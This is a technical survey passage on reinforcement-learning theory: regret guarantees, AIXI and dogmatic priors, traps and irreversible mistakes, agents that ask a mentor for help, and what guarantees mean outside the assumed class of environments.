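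"Always arm 1" has a Bayesian regret of about 280 coins under the least favourable prior, so the standard excludes it by a wide margin. Worst-case analysis thus amounts to averaging over a prior that is calculated rather than chosen by the designer. That prior changes with the horizon, so it is not a plausible belief about the world. Over a million rounds, it gives B a weight of about 0.10.

With infinitely many environments, there may be no least favourable prior. In the class of numbered buttons where only one button pays, the hardest prior would make every button equally likely to be the one that pays, but equal weights on infinitely many buttons can't sum to one. A prior can put equal weights on the first M buttons, and as M grows, the lowest Bayesian regret over n presses approaches n, the minimax regret of the class.

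### Scoring agents across all computable environments

Designers who want to assume as little as possible could average over every computable environment. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used such an average as a formal measure of intelligence, which they described informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

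Here V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, scaled between 0 and 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI has the highest score because it is Bayes-optimal for these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in this sense. Other agents may earn more in individual environments, but none has a higher average under the prior.

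*From AGI to ASI* also describes the prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary. The preference for short programs has a principled basis, but a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes both the length of the shortest program and the bound on the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for agents that act.

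Their simplest example is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m rounds and has two actions, 0 and 1. In the modified language, every program starts with m extra bits, one for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the environment swaps the two actions in that round. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so in each round both actions are equally likely to have any given effect. Experience doesn't help, because the bit for one round provides no information about the next. Every policy therefore has the same average reward and is Bayes-optimal. The example is artificial, since the language must be designed for a particular m, and the result no longer holds if the agent also cares about later rounds.

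### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior instead singles out one policy. Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy π, including "do nothing".

1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments, and let ξ be the weighted average of those environments. Choose a small threshold ε.
2. Define a new environment, "hell", that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the agent's first deviation, the reward is 0 forever.
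3. Mix the two, giving hell a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε). Every computable environment still has a positive weight, because each one has a share in ξ.
4. While the agent follows π, hell and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it sees. Nothing it observes can change their relative weights.
5. Suppose that the agent expects a reward of more than ε from continuing with π. Deviating earns nothing in hell and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice.

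With ε = 0.01, hell has a weight of about 99 per cent. If "do nothing" brings an expected reward of 0.05, the agent will never press a button that would earn it 1, because it values pressing the button at less than 0.01. It would experiment only if the expected reward from doing nothing fell to about 0.01.

In both this example and the pair A and B, the agent's usual behaviour provides no evidence about the alternative. But trying arm 2 once costs 0.2 coins however long the run, so a long enough horizon makes it worthwhile. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects its first deviation to lose it nearly all future reward, and a longer horizon increases the possible gain and the expected loss equally. This is consistent with the theorem about learnable classes, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

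A dogmatic prior can trap the agent even when the true environment is harmless. For example, it can keep the agent on any bandit arm that sometimes gives a reward, although trying another arm is never punished in a bandit. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If π gets only every third bit right, the dogmatic agent copies it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids the problem in this task because it ignores later punishment.

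These results mean that the Legg–Hutter score depends heavily on the prior. A dogmatic prior can bring any computable policy's average close to the maximum, so by this measure "do nothing" can be almost the most intelligent policy. An AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a test that uses an ordinary prior. It is also easy to design a test that AIXI fails. If the test gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to 1 forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while a constant policy that always takes some other action scores at least 0.999.

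The dogmatic prior remains a standard objection to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a reason the agent may never come to act optimally.

### Would a natural prior solve the problem?

The objection that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, and that a natural programming language would not produce one, depends on a definition of a natural machine, and no one has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by treating machines as simulating one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely. He looked for a stable distribution over machines under this process, but none exists.

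Another proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but this leaves open the choice of reference machine. According to Leike and Hutter's calculations, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the translation program in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the favoured policy π's description. Constant policies have very short descriptions, so the requirement is weakest against priors that favour them, even though these are the policies it most needs to exclude.

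Even a natural prior would not be enough for eventual success in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy achieves this, whatever positive weights it uses, and called the reason the "good enough effect". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the proof. In the true environment, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another starts a long period of exploration with no reward. If the agent kept exploring forever, it would learn to predict almost no reward from exploring. Its weight on the true environment would also never fall below the original weight, so it would expect more reward from the first action. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some point. There is then another computable environment with a larger reward that the agent never finds, as in Lattimore and Hutter's proof about deterministic policies.

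The same work describes when Bayes-optimal agents do succeed. For example, they succeed in finite Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to every state, provided that the prior covers only such environments and the effective horizon keeps growing. A dogmatic prior over this class can't make the agent expect permanent punishment, but if the horizon stays bounded, a long enough temporary punishment has the same effect.

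### More exploration

A second reply is to keep the prior but make the agent explore more than is Bayes-optimal. BayesExp does this with planned bursts of exploration. In general environments, Thompson sampling does it by drawing an environment at random according to the current weights, following the best policy for that environment over a whole effective horizon, and then drawing again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling's expected shortfall from the best value still achievable tends to zero in every environment of a countable class, for any prior that gives each environment positive weight.

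The extra exploration can cause large losses. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments with 1,001 arms. Arm 1 always pays 0.9999 coins, one of the other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, "always arm 1" loses 0.1 coins compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 coins. The constant policy isn't lucky here, since its regret is equally small in all 1,000 environments, so a standard that rejected every constant policy would wrongly reject it.

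An agent can also explore by letting a mentor who knows the environment better act in its place, as in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026). Over T steps, the expected number of these exploration steps is at most of order T^(2/3) log T, so their share tends to zero. The guarantee still depends on the weight the prior gives to the true environment.

### Optimism

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent optimistic instead of adding separate exploration periods. One of their examples is a line of six squares. The agent starts on the first, where the reward is 0. The next four squares each give −1 per visit, and the last gives either +1 or −1, depending on the environment. With γ = 0.9 and equal prior weights on the two environments, walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last square is good, and about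 −6.1 if it is bad and the agent then walks back. The average is −1.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays on the first square and never learns which environment it is in.

Suppose the designer adds a third environment, in which the last square gives 100, with a weight of 0.1. The walk now looks worth taking, so the agent discovers the truth even if the third environment is invented. Sunehag and Hutter prove a general result of this kind. If the prior includes the true environment and, from some time on, the agent never underestimates the best achievable value, then it doesn't miss opportunities by undervaluing them, though it may overestimate them. The value of its policy eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best value still achievable.

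Sunehag and Hutter also let the agent use several priors at once and follow the plan with the highest expected reward under any of them. Then only one of the priors needs to be optimistic at any given time. The designer can include several programming languages that seem natural instead of choosing one. They say that this eases the problem of choosing a machine without fully solving it.

An optimistic agent can also do without prior weights. For a finite class of deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's agent assumes the most favourable environment that fits its observations and keeps that assumption until an observation contradicts it. With 11 environments and γ = 0.99, there are at most about 4,600 rounds in which its value falls short of the best still achievable by more than 1 per cent of the maximum. The same bound holds in all 11 environments, because each wrong assumption can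 cause such a shortfall for only about one effective horizon before the agent drops it.

With random rewards, the agent drops an environment once the observations are much less likely under it than under another. In the pair of environments A and B, an optimistic agent assumes it is in B, because B offers more reward, so it plays arm 2. If it drops B when the observations are less than a hundredth as likely in B as in A, it stops playing arm 2 once losses exceed wins by six. Its regret is about 3 coins in A and 12 in B, even if the designer thinks B is almost impossible.

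This works well in bandits, where trying an arm does little harm. But added exploration or optimism can lead an agent to take the actions that a dogmatic prior treats as fatal. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy their bounds by destroying itself, since afterwards it does as well as it still can. When some actions really are fatal, refusing to experiment may be the better policy.

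## What can be guaranteed when mistakes cannot be undone?

An agent that plays the worse arm of a bandit loses a little reward and can switch arms in the next round, but a surgical robot that cuts the wrong artery cannot undo the mistake. A trap is an action or state that makes the agent permanently lose a substantial part of the value it could have had. When traps are possible, even a class of two very simple environments can be unlearnable.

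### Heaven and hell

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons in the first round, and nothing it does later affects its reward. In environment L, the reward in every round is 1 if the agent pressed left and 0 if it pressed right. In environment R, the rewards are swapped.

"Always left" has no regret in L and loses all n coins in R. Randomising can at best halve this worst-case regret. If a policy presses left with probability q, its regret is (1 − q)n in L and qn in R. These sum to n, so the larger is at least n/2. A coin toss gives exactly n/2 in both environments, so the minimax regret is half a coin per round. By contrast, the minimax regret of the bandits A and B over 10,000 rounds is about 3.8 coins out of a possible 2,000.

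A longer horizon doesn't help, because no evidence arrives before the first press. The class {L, R} is therefore not learnable, although {L} and {R} are each learnable on their own. If R has prior weight p, the lowest possible Bayesian regret per round is the smaller of p and 1 − p at every horizon. An agent that gets to heaven had either prior knowledge or luck, and its rewards are perfect in both cases.

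An agent can learn a class of environments even when some mistakes cannot be undone. The company that could never move its factory could still order surveys before building, but in the heaven-and-hell pair, the agent must make the irreversible choice before it has any evidence. A safe alternative would also limit the damage. If a third button always gave a reward of 0.9, pressing it every round would keep the regret at 0.1 per round in both environments, without luck or learning.

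Regret also depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button leads to heaven. Every policy then has an expected reward of n/2, so every policy has zero regret and neither button is a trap. Yet the agent is just as likely to end up in hell as it was when L and R had equal prior weights.

### How standard theory avoids the problem

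Most regret bounds assume that mistakes can be undone. One common assumption is that the environment resets. If it returns to the panel every five rounds, an agent can press left in the first episode and switch to right if that fails. The agent then loses at most 5 coins, however long the run. The PAC and Uniform-PAC bounds for episodic problems rely on such resets.

Another assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. If hell had a hidden door back to the panel, the agent would lose only the time it took to find the door. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically when there are traps.

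*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that theorists can also change the benchmark, comparing the agent only with the best it can do from its current position. Asymptotic optimality uses this benchmark. On the heaven-and-hell pair, every policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal, because all actions are equally good after the first press. The criterion that excluded "always arm 1" for the bandits therefore accepts "always left" here.

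*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) notes that algorithms with random exploration phases eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulator. Such an algorithm is acceptable for controlling a spaceship or operating on a patient only if the simulator is accurate enough for the agent to finish learning there.

### Agents that try everything

Meeting the weaker benchmark can leave an agent worse off. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will be either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum.

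The proof shows that the agent must try everything.

1. Suppose that the agent repeatedly finds itself at the edge of a cliff, and that it jumps only a finite number of times.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far, but in which one more jump brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that jump, so it sees the same things in both environments. Its value stays below the maximum, and in the second environment its shortfall never disappears.
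4. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore jump infinitely often if it keeps returning to the cliff. The same argument applies to any computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

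An agent can escape destruction only if opportunities for it stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. The word suits a person or an autopilot, which would have lost most of its ordinary abilities if it had no opportunity to destroy itself, but not a chess program, which never had one. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, or when. A similar result holds for weak asymptotic optimality, where opportunities for destruction may continue but must become rare.

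Designers could try to satisfy the exception by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that recognised this could stop exploring. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even when such rewards are available.

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring, which looks more sensible when mistakes cannot be undone. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of one half to this round never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the second action will never give a reward. The expected value of another attempt would then be at most 0.46,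 so the agent stays with the safe action. It may miss a large reward, as may anyone who never jumps from a height to test whether they can fly.

### Learning from an adviser

An agent can get evidence about traps without entering them if someone else already knows where they are. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act in its place, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. If its horizon is bounded and its prior includes the mentor's true policy, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. But this guarantee also measures performance from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count losses from earlier mistakes.

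Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, gives a bound that does count them. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser, and when it delegates it sees what the adviser did and what happened next. The environment is one of a known, finite list of Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In each of them, the adviser must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state the adviser

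- never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run
- takes an optimal action with a probability above ε

A sane adviser presses left in L and right in R, so one delegation solves the heaven-and-hell problem. No action is a trap in bandits A and B, so even an adviser who picks each arm with probability one half is sane for any ε below one half. Always delegating to that adviser would lose 1,000 coins in 10,000 rounds, so the agent must learn to do better.

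Kosoy's algorithm adds a safety test to Thompson sampling. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, because a single one could otherwise make it delegate forever.

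As γ approaches 1, the regret per round is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). In terms of n = 1/(1 − γ), total regret is of order n^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order n^(1/4), except with a small probability. Ignoring constants, n = 100 million gives a regret of 0.01 per round and 100 delegations.

The constants are large, however. With 10 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.5, n must exceed about 9 million before the bound falls below the maximum possible regret, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The bound also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so it is of little use when there are many.

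A more basic limitation is that the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, because the agent's knowledge of traps comes from the adviser. Kosoy acknowledges that this demand is unrealistic for humans and makes the theory unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes.

### When small mistakes add up to a trap

Kosoy expected these results to extend to many other environments, but not to all. A counterexample uses two environments and three actions, a, b and "commit". The agent gets no reward until it commits. If it commits after 1,000 rounds, it can get rewards during the next 1,000 rounds, but never again after that. The fraction of those rounds that give a reward equals the fraction of the agent's actions before committing that were a in one environment, or b in the other.

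Suppose the adviser tosses a coin between a and b in each round and commits at the right time. This adviser seems sane, because it picks the right action with probability one half and a single wrong action loses only about one coin. But it behaves identically in both environments, and the rewards provide no evidence until the agent has committed, when it is too late. If the agent chooses a in a share s of the 1,000 rounds, it earns 1,000s coins in one environment and 1,000(1 − s) in the other, so in one of them it earns at most 500. The class is therefore not learnable, even with the adviser.

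No single choice between a and b is a trap here, but a thousand of these choices together lose half the value. This example can't occur in a finite Markov decision process, because a finite set of states can't record an ever-growing count of past actions. To rule out such cases in general, the adviser would also have to avoid small losses that appear only much later, which would be a far stronger demand on a human.

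### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) replaces the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

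Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Total regret must tend to zero as T grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that average regret tend to zero. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe per round has an average loss of only 0.001, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

The similarity assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If two inputs are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action for one on the other changes the payoff by at most Ld, where L is a constant. For example, if the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too.

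This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range split into f equal sections. A coin toss determines which of two actions is safe in each section, so the learner cannot use a query in one section to infer which action is safe in another. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes catastrophe with probability L/(2f).

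If the number of sections, f, is much larger than the number of queries, the agent must guess in most rounds and is wrong about half the time. The average danger of a wrong action is L/(4f), so the regret over T rounds is about LT/(8f). With L = 1, a million rounds and 100 queries, the proof uses 10,000 sections, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is a few in a million.

The result concerns uniform guarantees because the number of sections grows with T. If the number of sections is fixed, a simple policy can succeed. Suppose there are 100 sections, and the agent asks the mentor in the first 32,000 of a million rounds, then copies the mentor's action for the nearest input it asked about. It makes mistakes only near the edges of sections, where they do little harm, and its total chance of catastrophe is below 3 per cent. With 178,000 sections, any agent that asks this often has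 a chance of catastrophe of more than 40 per cent, averaged over the coin tosses. A user who doesn't know how finely the safe and dangerous cases are mixed can't tell which figure applies.

To get a uniform guarantee, Plaut and colleagues restrict the mentor's policy to a known class. The class can have finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated, meaning that, for some fixed σ, no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If any sequence of inputs is allowed, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force by choosing inputs one at a time. Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, as the earlier guessing game shows.

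The algorithm predicts the mentor's action by a weighted vote among the policies in the class, and it updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every input where it has seen the mentor take the predicted action. The voting limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each one. The guarantee fails without local generalization, even if the policy class has finite VC dimension.

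For inputs with n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In later work, Plaut and colleagues obtain slightly more regret, of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), but use fewer queries, about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives these rates for a million rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret, earlier algorithm | Share of rounds with a query, earlier algorithm | Regret, later algorithm | Share of rounds with a query, later algorithm |
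|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

Both quantities tend to zero, but extremely slowly when the inputs have many dimensions, because the agent has to ask about every region of the input space. An X-ray image has thousands of pixels, so in practice the guarantee would require a much simpler description of the image.

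### From safety to reward

An agent may need to achieve something as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible moves, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret therefore grows in every later round.

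The proof divides the agent's loss into the part due to being in worse states than the mentor and the part due to taking worse actions in those states. Local generalization now also applies to the probabilities of the next state. Departing from the mentor's path can lose the agent at most one coin in each remaining round, so the total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem, measured as a sum. Since the regret in the catastrophe problem tends to zero, the regret per round does too. Both the total regret and the number of queries are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

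The benchmark is the mentor rather than the best policy, so an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser, but only if there are finitely many states and hypotheses and the adviser never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues don't require the states or hypotheses to be finite, but their agent must know the class of mentor policies, observe the full state and measure perfectly how similar two states are. The last condition amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody has a detector that can do this.

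*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain when an action seems too risky. The agent can lose any amount from a single action but gain only a limited amount. The paper proves two impossibility results and gives a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for any fixed distribution of inputs.

### Can thinking replace trial and error?

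People sometimes avoid disasters that nobody has experienced, which suggests that an intelligent agent might need neither a mentor nor luck. Kosoy debated this with a critic online.

Kosoy suggested that humanity avoids traps mainly because its environment is favourable. One person or small group can rarely lead everyone into a trap, so history resembles episodic learning, with each human life as an episode. Kosoy also proposed that an agent may be able to explore each "layer of reality" safely once it has studied the earlier ones.

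The critic replied that people avoid traps by thinking. They restricted CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and they don't start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. The critic thought a guarantee of eventual success in a broad class of environments was the wrong aim for decisions on this scale, and that it would be better to give the agent a good prior and let it maximise expected utility. The prior could reflect facts about physics, for example that the same laws hold everywhere and that the effects of most local actions die away.

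Kosoy answered that "learning" here means only that the agent doesn't know the true environment at the start. The theorems make no assumption about how the agent reaches its decisions, so they apply both to agents that reason and to agents that experiment. No amount of reasoning reveals which button leads to heaven in the heaven-and-hell pair. Kosoy also objected that an agent with a simple prior may do very badly in a particular world, for example by never lifting its left arm because it suspects that this leads to hell. A theory of intelligence should therefore explain why an agent's prior suits its world. The critic thought evolution explained this, since it selects the priors that work from among many, but agreed that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe.

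Kosoy is right that thinking can't replace assumptions about the environment, but the critic's examples show which assumptions are useful. A laboratory experiment can show that chlorine destroys ozone without harming the atmosphere, as long as the same chemistry holds in both places. An agent that can rely on such connections can learn about some traps without falling into them. Kosoy's idea of layers would make this a general condition on environments, but Kosoy conceded that this condition might amount to little more than assuming the agent's prior is learnable.

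## What does a guarantee say outside its class of environments?

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that the true environment belongs to the environment class. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. For a Bayesian agent, it means that the prior gives the true environment positive weight. If the assumption is false, the theorems no longer apply, and a policy with low regret in every environment in the class may do as badly as possible in the true one.

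The assumption that the true environment is in the class is hard to defend for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world is far too complex for the agent to compute. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, adds that the agent is part of the world. A complete model of the world would have to contain a model of the agent, and that model can't fit inside the agent. If it did, the agent could look up its own predicted action and do the opposite.

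Matolcsi gives simple examples of policies that have low regret throughout a large class of environments but do poorly outside it.

### The alternating sequence

Suppose an agent has two actions, X, which is always free, and Y, which always costs one coin. In each round the agent also observes a 0 or a 1. The class consists of all bandits, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 depend only on the action in that round. The agent plays Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first deviation, it plays X forever.

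Let q be the probability of observing 0 after playing Y. The agent plays Y in the first round with certainty, in the second with probability q, in the third with probability q(1 − q), in the fourth with probability q²(1 − q), and so on. The expected number of plays of Y is the sum of these probabilities:

(1 + q)/(1 − q(1 − q))

For a fair coin, which is the case Matolcsi calculates, this is exactly 2. The maximum is about 2.15, when q is about 0.73, so the policy has a uniform guarantee of 2.2 coins over all bandits, however long the run.

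An environment where the observations actually alternate is not a bandit, because the observation depends on the round. In such an environment, the agent plays Y forever and loses a coin every round, although X is free.

The pattern doesn't have to be exact. Suppose that, from round 100 on, the agent switches permanently to X as soon as more than a quarter of its observations have repeated the previous one. In any bandit, at least half of the observations are repeats on average, so the agent soon switches. But if the observations alternate with one error in 20, fewer than a tenth are repeats, and the agent almost certainly keeps playing Y.

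This is nearly the reverse of the problem with lucky policies. "Always arm 1" does well in A by coincidence, and requiring the guarantee to cover B as well rules it out. The policy with the alternating trigger does well in every environment of its class and fails only where the guarantee doesn't apply, so checking its regret within the class can't reveal the failure.

### A larger class and a different trigger

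The obvious remedy is to enlarge the class. Suppose it contains all finite-state environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. One of these, with two states, produces the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the class can't fail on that sequence.

A guarantee for one class of environments can fail in an environment outside that class. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are square-free but 4, 8 and 9 are not. Consider the sequence with a 1 in every square-free round and a 0 in every other round. It never settles into a repeating cycle, so every finite-state environment gives it a probability that tends to zero as the sequence lengthens. An agent can play Y for as long as it sees this sequence and then switch to a good learning policy, and its average regret will still tend to zero in every environment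 of the class.

The guarantee is now only per-environment. An environment with a million states can reproduce the first million terms exactly, and the agent loses about a million coins there before it switches.

Matolcsi admits that these policies look contrived, since it is unclear why training would produce an agent with such a trigger. But a proof of low regret doesn't exclude them. The trigger can also be a sequence that is simple and common in the real world but extremely unlikely under every environment in the class.

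### False promises in Morse code

Bayes-optimality rules out these triggers in one special case. Suppose the prior covers only environments where actions don't influence observations, and at least one of them gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Replacing Y with X after any history then raises the expected reward, so a Bayes-optimal policy never plays Y.

The argument fails once the prior includes environments where actions do influence observations. In Matolcsi's next example, Y still costs one coin, and each observation of a 1 costs ten. The agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, but the agent doesn't know this. The observations spell out a message in Morse code: play Y until round 1,000, and 1,000 rounds of zeros will follow. The agent does so, but the zeros don't follow. A new message then contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000, and so on.

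Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose the prior gives fairly high weight to environments where such a promise is true, with a separate environment for each deadline, and all its other environments are very unlikely to produce Morse code. Then each broken promise rules out only one environment, and the next message makes the agent believe the next promise.

In round t, the agent compares a sure loss of one coin now with a gain of ten coins at about round 10t, which it expects with probability at least one half. It complies as long as 5γ^(9t) is greater than 1, which holds until t is roughly 0.18/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, that is about round 1,800, when about 16 per cent of the total discount weight has passed. This share stays the same as γ approaches 1, so the regret doesn't vanish.

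No environment in the prior contains a trap, because each promise concerns a limited number of rounds. The class can therefore be learnable, in which case the Bayes-optimal policies learn every environment in it. They fail here because the environment that keeps breaking its promises is not in the class.

### Predicting part of a sequence

The Morse code example needs an odd prior, so a prior that favours simple environments might avoid the problem. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a related question about prediction, where the agent's choices can't affect what happens. The predictor is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computable sources of data with the same kind of prior as AIXI.

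Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. If no program can generate the odd-numbered bits, even with the help of random numbers, the true source is outside the class, but a child would still soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that Solomonoff induction learns them too, but only in its normalised form. Some programs stop producing output, so the ordinary version assigns some probability to the sequence ending. On certain sequences of repeated bits, this probability repeatedly becomes substantial, and the probability of the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. The normalised version rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to 1. It eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule determines, provided the rule gives an answer (possibly "no prediction") after every history.

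They left three questions open: how fast the predictions converge, what happens if the rule can fail to give an answer, and whether the result extends to random patterns, such as even-numbered bits that are 0 with probability 0.8.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, answer the first question. They prove that the sum of the squared errors on the selected bits is finite, which implies convergence, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. For some rules, the sum of the errors themselves grows without bound, though very slowly. By contrast, if a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors sum to at most about 0.7k plus a constant. They also note that the 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result from a private communication.

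For random patterns, the question remains open for the ordinary normalised predictor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) settles it for a variant in which programs can query an oracle about the output of other programs that use the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. In this setting, a rule sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit after each history. If the rule can be described in 100 bits, the expected number of predictions that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, ignoring a constant.

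This bound holds for every data source that obeys the rule, computable or not. It is a uniform guarantee over a set of environments that the rule describes only in part.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism applies the same idea to agents that act. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for analysing learning agents without assuming that the true environment is in the class. Each hypothesis, called a law, is a set of environments. One law might contain every environment in which touching a particular stove always burns the agent. The agent assigns no probabilities to the environments within a law, so it judges each policy by the environment where that policy does worst.

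Let V(π, ν) be the expected reward of policy π in environment ν. The regret of π under a law Θ is

R(π, Θ) = max over π* of min over ν ∈ Θ of V(π*, ν) − min over ν ∈ Θ of V(π, ν)

The first term is the highest reward that any policy can guarantee under the law, and the second is the reward that π guarantees. Learnability is defined as it is for environments, with this regret in place of the ordinary one. If each law contains a single environment, the two definitions agree.

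Realizability now requires only that the true environment obey some useful law in the class. If it obeys a law Θ, the agent earns at least the best reward that can be guaranteed under Θ, minus the agent's regret. Traps are still a problem, so the known results cover classes without them, such as laws for bandits and for finite-state environments where every state stays reachable.

### Which failures remain?

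If we add the law "any observations may occur" to the first example, where only Y costs anything, "Always X" guarantees a cost of zero. The policy with the alternating trigger loses a coin per round in the worst case, because the law permits the alternating sequence. The law rules out policies with the square-free trigger, or any other trigger of this kind, in the same way.

The failures return if the agent's losses also depend on the observations. Matolcsi supposes that each 1 costs ten coins, as in the Morse code example, and that the laws are bandits with a range of permitted probabilities. We can picture an opponent who knows the policy and picks the worst probabilities that the law permits. To keep the alternating sequence going, the opponent must be able to make a 1 almost certain in any round. But an opponent who can do that can also produce a 1 in nearly every round, which costs the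 agent about ten coins per round, while alternation and the trigger together cost only six. The trigger therefore doesn't affect the worst case, and the policy's regret stays low.

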